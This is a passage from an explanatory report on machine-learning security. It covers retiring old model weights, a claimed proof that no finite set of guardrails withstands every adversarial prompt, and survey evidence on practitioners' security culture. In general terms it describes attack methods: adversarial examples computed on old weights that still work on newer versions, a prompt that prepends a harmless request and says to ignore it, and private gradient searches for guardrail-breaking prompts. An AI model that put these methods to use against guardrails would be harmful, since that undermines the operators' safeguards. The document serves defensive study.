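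An incident report can also help other companies that use the same parent model or supplier. Sharing these reports remains difficult. NIST found little guidance on reporting incidents and cites a complaint that each incident database uses its own criteria.

### Retiring old models

A retired model no longer answers queries, but its weights can still help an attacker because its replacement often has similar weights. Suppose each update of the 100-feature classifier reverses the signs of a random 5% of its weights. As with a fine-tuned parent model, an attack computed on the previous version is about a tenth weaker against the current one, and each further update removes about a tenth of its remaining strength. With changes of 0.1 per feature, an attack computed on weights six versions old still lowers the current model's score by 0.53 on average, which is enough to flip a score of 0.5, while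 the average reduction with weights seven versions old is only 0.48.

Old weights need the same protection as current ones until tests show that attacks computed on them no longer work on the current model. Deleting them includes finding the copies in backups and on test servers. NCSC adds that a model can reveal information about its training data, so operators should dispose of the model as carefully as the data.

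An operator may need to keep some old models for rollback, or to explain a past decision to a customer or a court. NCSC suggests considering whether the logs would be enough for that, or whether the weights or training data are necessary. The operator can encrypt each archived version with its own key, store the key separately and destroy it when the retention period ends. Destroying the key makes every remaining encrypted copy unreadable, but it doesn't affect weights that customers have already downloaded.

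### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, lead author of the agency's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, argues that the work of securing a language model after release can never end. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), Vassilev says that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that keep a model from answering requests its operator forbids.

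Vassilev's argument adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He treats a guardrail as a program, called a checker, that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He also assumes that prompts can be any length. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless request in front of it and telling the model to ignore that request.

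His main theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify. In the 2025 preprint, Vassilev proves it with an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large number, such as a billion. Only finitely many programs are a billion bits long or shorter, so they can print only finitely many of the forbidden prompts. For all the others, it is true that no program of that length prints them.
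2. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
3. This program contains the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits, and a fixed amount of code for the search. If the total is under a billion bits, the program has printed a prompt that no program so short can print.
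4. That is a contradiction, so the checker never verifies the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. If the search code is longer than a billion bits, a larger number gives the same result.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but there are still far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

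In June 2026, NIST summarised Vassilev's practical conclusion as three continuing tasks. Red teams should keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers should keep updating the guardrails against those prompts, and operators should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

### How far the proof reaches

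The checker can't verify a particular statement about the length of computer programs, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether to block a prompt. The preprint doesn't separately prove that failing at the first task means failing at the second. The theorem also applies to the checker of a chatbot that answers ten listed questions and refuses everything else, yet no prompt outside the list gets past that checker.

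The conclusion is more convincing for chatbots that accept open-ended requests, though other reasons support it better. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for help with a crime. A filter must either block it and turn away students or allow it and risk helping a thief. *The Attacker Moves Second* also provides direct evidence, having got past most of the twelve defences it tested.

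The theorem also does not establish how hard it is to find a successful prompt. Vassilev stresses that his proof gives attackers no recipe, and a guardrail's value depends on the cost of the search. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a working prompt, which then earns the attacker $500 a day. The attacker loses $5,000 if the operator blocks the prompt after ten days, but makes $5,000 if blocking it takes 30 days. The operator can raise the cost of the search by having red teams find the easy prompts before attackers do, shorten the period of use by updating faster, and reduce the daily earnings by limiting what the model can do.

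These sums get worse if the same prompt works on several companies' models, which Vassilev says often happens soon after someone discovers a weakness. They are worse still for models with published weights, because an attacker can keep an old copy, use its gradients to search for prompts in private and ignore every later update.

The proof is compatible with certificates for small numerical changes, because it shows only that every checker misses some truths. A certificate covers one input, one fixed set of weights and one stated budget. For the 100-feature classifier, the calculation 0.5 − 10ε is the entire proof of the certificate, and theorems about arbitrary prompts don't invalidate it. The certificate stays valid until someone changes the weights.

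## What does security culture contribute?

An organization tests its models against attacks, limits queries and deletes old weights only if someone on staff knows why these steps matter and has time to do them. A security culture makes this likely through the training, named owners, regular reviews and leadership support described earlier, and by letting staff report mistakes without blame.

NCSC wants technical staff to know about a range of attacks on machine learning, and suggests MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and case studies, as a source. It also draws attention to people who build models with low-code or automated tools, who may not think of themselves as developers but whose models have the same weaknesses. A team that works in short cycles, called sprints, could hold a security review in each one.

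Reporting without blame is part of what Apruzzese and colleagues call a "just culture", in which people expect mistakes to happen, trace them to problems in the organisation and learn from them. They propose it for researchers who publish code, but it also applies to an engineer who has left a copy of the weights on an open server. An engineer who expects punishment may quietly delete the copy, so the company never checks whether anyone downloaded it.

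Naming a responsible person can further discourage reporting, because an owner who gets blamed for every leak also has a reason to keep quiet. A company can reduce this risk by holding the owner responsible for running the tests and reporting what goes wrong, rather than for every successful attack.

### From a training course to a failed attack

The NCSC is concerned that practitioners who don't know their models' weaknesses, or lack the tools to assess them, may introduce vulnerabilities. Someone who has never heard of gradient-based attacks won't ask for tests against them or a limit on queries.

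Culture affects an attack only through a series of steps. Suppose the file-sharing company from the earlier examples is about to put its server model into its desktop program.

| What has to happen | What makes it more likely | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer realises that customers could extract the weights and compute exact gradients | Training | Nobody sees a problem |
| The engineer raises it before release | A review at a fixed point | The warning comes after customers have the weights |
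| Someone decides to train a separate desktop model | A named owner | Each team leaves it to another |
| The company trains and tests the second model | Time and budget from leaders | The decision stays on paper |
| The server model resists attacks computed on the desktop model | The quality of the defence | Adversarial examples transfer |

Security culture has little influence on the last step, which depends on how well the defence works. Blame-free reporting matters later, for example if someone leaks the server model's weights and the company has to replace them.

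Training alone may achieve little if the later steps are weak. Suppose training raises the chance that an engineer spots the problem from 50% to 90%, each of the next three steps has a 50% chance of success, and the finished defence stops 75% of attacks. On average, the company then stops about 8% of attacks instead of 5%. If all four steps had a 90% chance, it would stop about 49%. These probabilities are illustrative, but in any similar chain, training has more effect when the other arrangements are in place.

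### What practitioners know

NCSC's claim that many practitioners don't know about these weaknesses has fairly good support. In the conference talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. The talk's abstract does not name the survey, but the figure matches an earlier study from Microsoft, where Anderson worked.

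For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the people responsible for building models and for security at 28 organisations. They report that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but elsewhere give the figure as 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer satisfactorily. Only five of the 28 said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

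Of the 28 organisations, 22 were in security-sensitive fields and none was a startup, so they were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share without the right tools could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%. The figure is also based on what organisations said about themselves by early 2020, so it is a poor estimate of how many could resist an attack today.

Many of the security analysts interviewed expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against attack already, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company. A team that believes this has no reason to test its own model. Some organisations left security to the supplier of their machine-learning service.

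Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 29% said they knew about attacks on it. The second figure may be lower among practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Some participants also misunderstood the threat. Of the 49 replies that explained why altered inputs were not a relevant danger, five were about the quality of the training data, which such an attack does not change.

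*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners' awareness of security and privacy threats was fairly low. Awareness rose with years of work in machine learning but not with level of education. Later papers differ on whether the sample was 83 or 72 people.

Practitioners can also have a defence without realising it. In 13 of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners mentioned some kind of protection. All 13 interviews included conventional measures such as encryption or passwords, and eight included a defence specific to machine learning. However, the interviewees often thought of the machine-learning defences as an ordinary part of their data processing, not as security. An engineer who doesn't know that a processing step protects the model might remove it to save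 time.

### Who is supposed to act?

Practitioners lack more than knowledge. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what kept them from defending their models. Almost none had attacked a model before release or considered doing so, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards.

Employers rarely made defending models against attacks part of practitioners' jobs. Practitioners learned what their projects, compliance rules and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. The material available to them on the subject was mostly research papers. Machine-learning and security teams worked separately, nobody had clear responsibility for defending the model, and other goals took priority. Several participants regarded machine learning and security as completely separate fields.

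These findings fit the chain above, since they describe failures at every step culture is supposed to affect. But the researchers recruited participants through a freelancing website and looked for obstacles, not how common they are. Several participants also worked on forecasts from a company's internal data. If outsiders can't alter a sales forecast's inputs, skipping the attack test may be sensible.

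A newer survey suggests that concern about attacks on models is tied more closely to a background in security than to one in machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035). The researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning.

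Twelve people are too few to settle the question. The researchers ran six of these comparisons, and a standard correction for that number would require p below about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The survey also measured concern, which is only the first step towards securing a model.

### Does knowledge change what people do?

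Grosse and colleagues' survey offers some evidence that security culture contributes to protection. Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning reported significantly more protective measures in their organisations (p = 0.0024). The seven measures surveyed included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so having more of them doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

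The direction of causation is also unclear. Organisations had more measures if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had used machine learning for longer. An attack could lead a company both to add protections and to teach its staff about the threat. Grosse and colleagues describe the relationship between knowledge and concern as a chicken-and-egg problem.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a larger survey, in which Grosse and a partly different team questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of AI security correlated with the access limits most relevant to gradients: how many queries outsiders could send, whether they saw the outputs, and whether they could get the weights. About 16% of respondents let outsiders send their model unlimited queries.

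The researchers suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. A company that sells predictions has to answer queries, however much its engineers know. They conclude that security is not a primary influence on these choices and that regulation is needed, which directly challenges reliance on culture.

The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, though. Because the researchers tested 56 relationships, they used a strict threshold, and the weakest correlation to meet it was 0.23. They also asked about access, not defences, so they would have missed the adversarial training that a well-informed team with a public model might use while leaving queries unlimited.

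Participants who knew more about AI were safer in one respect. They used less training data from public sources, which gives attackers fewer chances to poison the data. They may have done so for reasons other than security, such as data quality.

### Evidence from ordinary software

In an experiment by Acar and colleagues, cited by Mink and colleagues, Android developers who could consult only a question-and-answer website wrote significantly less secure code than those who had the official documentation or books. Good information can therefore help developers write more secure code, at least during a short task.

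Other experiments suggest that instructions matter more than knowledge. Boenisch and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and colleagues with computer science students, 20 of whom completed a coding task. The use of security measures rose significantly only when the researchers explicitly asked for them, and students who knew good security practice did not always write secure code. A release rule that requires an attack test is the equivalent instruction for model developers.

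Microsoft is the most prominent example of a whole company changing its habits. After the Code Red worm exploited a one-line programming error in 2001, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in early 2002 and paired security experts with developers to fix known faults. This routine grew into its Security Development Lifecycle. According to Kumar and colleagues, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

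Those are large drops, but nobody can tell how much culture contributed to them. The lifecycle combines training with reviews and tools, and the new products differed from the old ones in many other ways. The number of reported faults also depends on how hard people look for them. A comparison with similar products made without the lifecycle would be much better evidence, but Kumar and colleagues give none.

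The benefit of security culture may also be smaller for models than for conventional software. A programmer can remove the fault that Code Red exploited by correcting a line of code, but an ordinary classifier has no such line to correct, because its adversarial examples come from what it learned. A trained reviewer can ask for adversarial training or a better test, but neither removes every adversarial example.

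### What a direct test would take

None of these surveys and interviews measured whether trained teams build models that resist more gradient-based attacks. Kakkad and colleagues also developed two training exercises in which students poison a model's training data, but they evaluated only how well the exercises held students' interest, which doesn't show whether those students will later build more resistant models.

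A direct test would randomly choose which teams get the training first, then have the same outside testers attack every team's model. The number of teams needed in each group is about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across teams, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If σ is 15 percentage points and d is 10, the trial needs about 36 teams in each group. Few companies have 72 teams building comparable models, so several would have to cooperate.

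### The case that remains

The argument for a security culture is that people must start and maintain the technical practices, and that some parts of the culture require few resources. Anderson adds a reason from a security exercise at Microsoft, which found that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. Staff can maintain these controls without understanding gradients, and doing so protects the weights from all kinds of thieves.

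Whether a training course pays for itself depends on how likely the later steps are to succeed. Suppose a one-day course for the file-sharing company's engineers costs $8,000, including their time, and a successful attack would cost $400,000. To break even, the course has to lower the yearly chance of a successful attack by two percentage points. Suppose also that an undefended company has a 20% chance of suffering such an attack in a year. Using the earlier probabilities, the course lowers that risk by only 0.75 points if the later steps each have a 50% chance of success, but by 4.4 points if they each have a 90% chance.

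The company should therefore begin with the later steps. It can name an owner for the malware model, set aside money for testing, and refuse to release any version without a recent attack test. The release rule works even if most engineers have never heard of a gradient-based attack, as long as the person who runs the test knows how to do it well. That person should get the training first.
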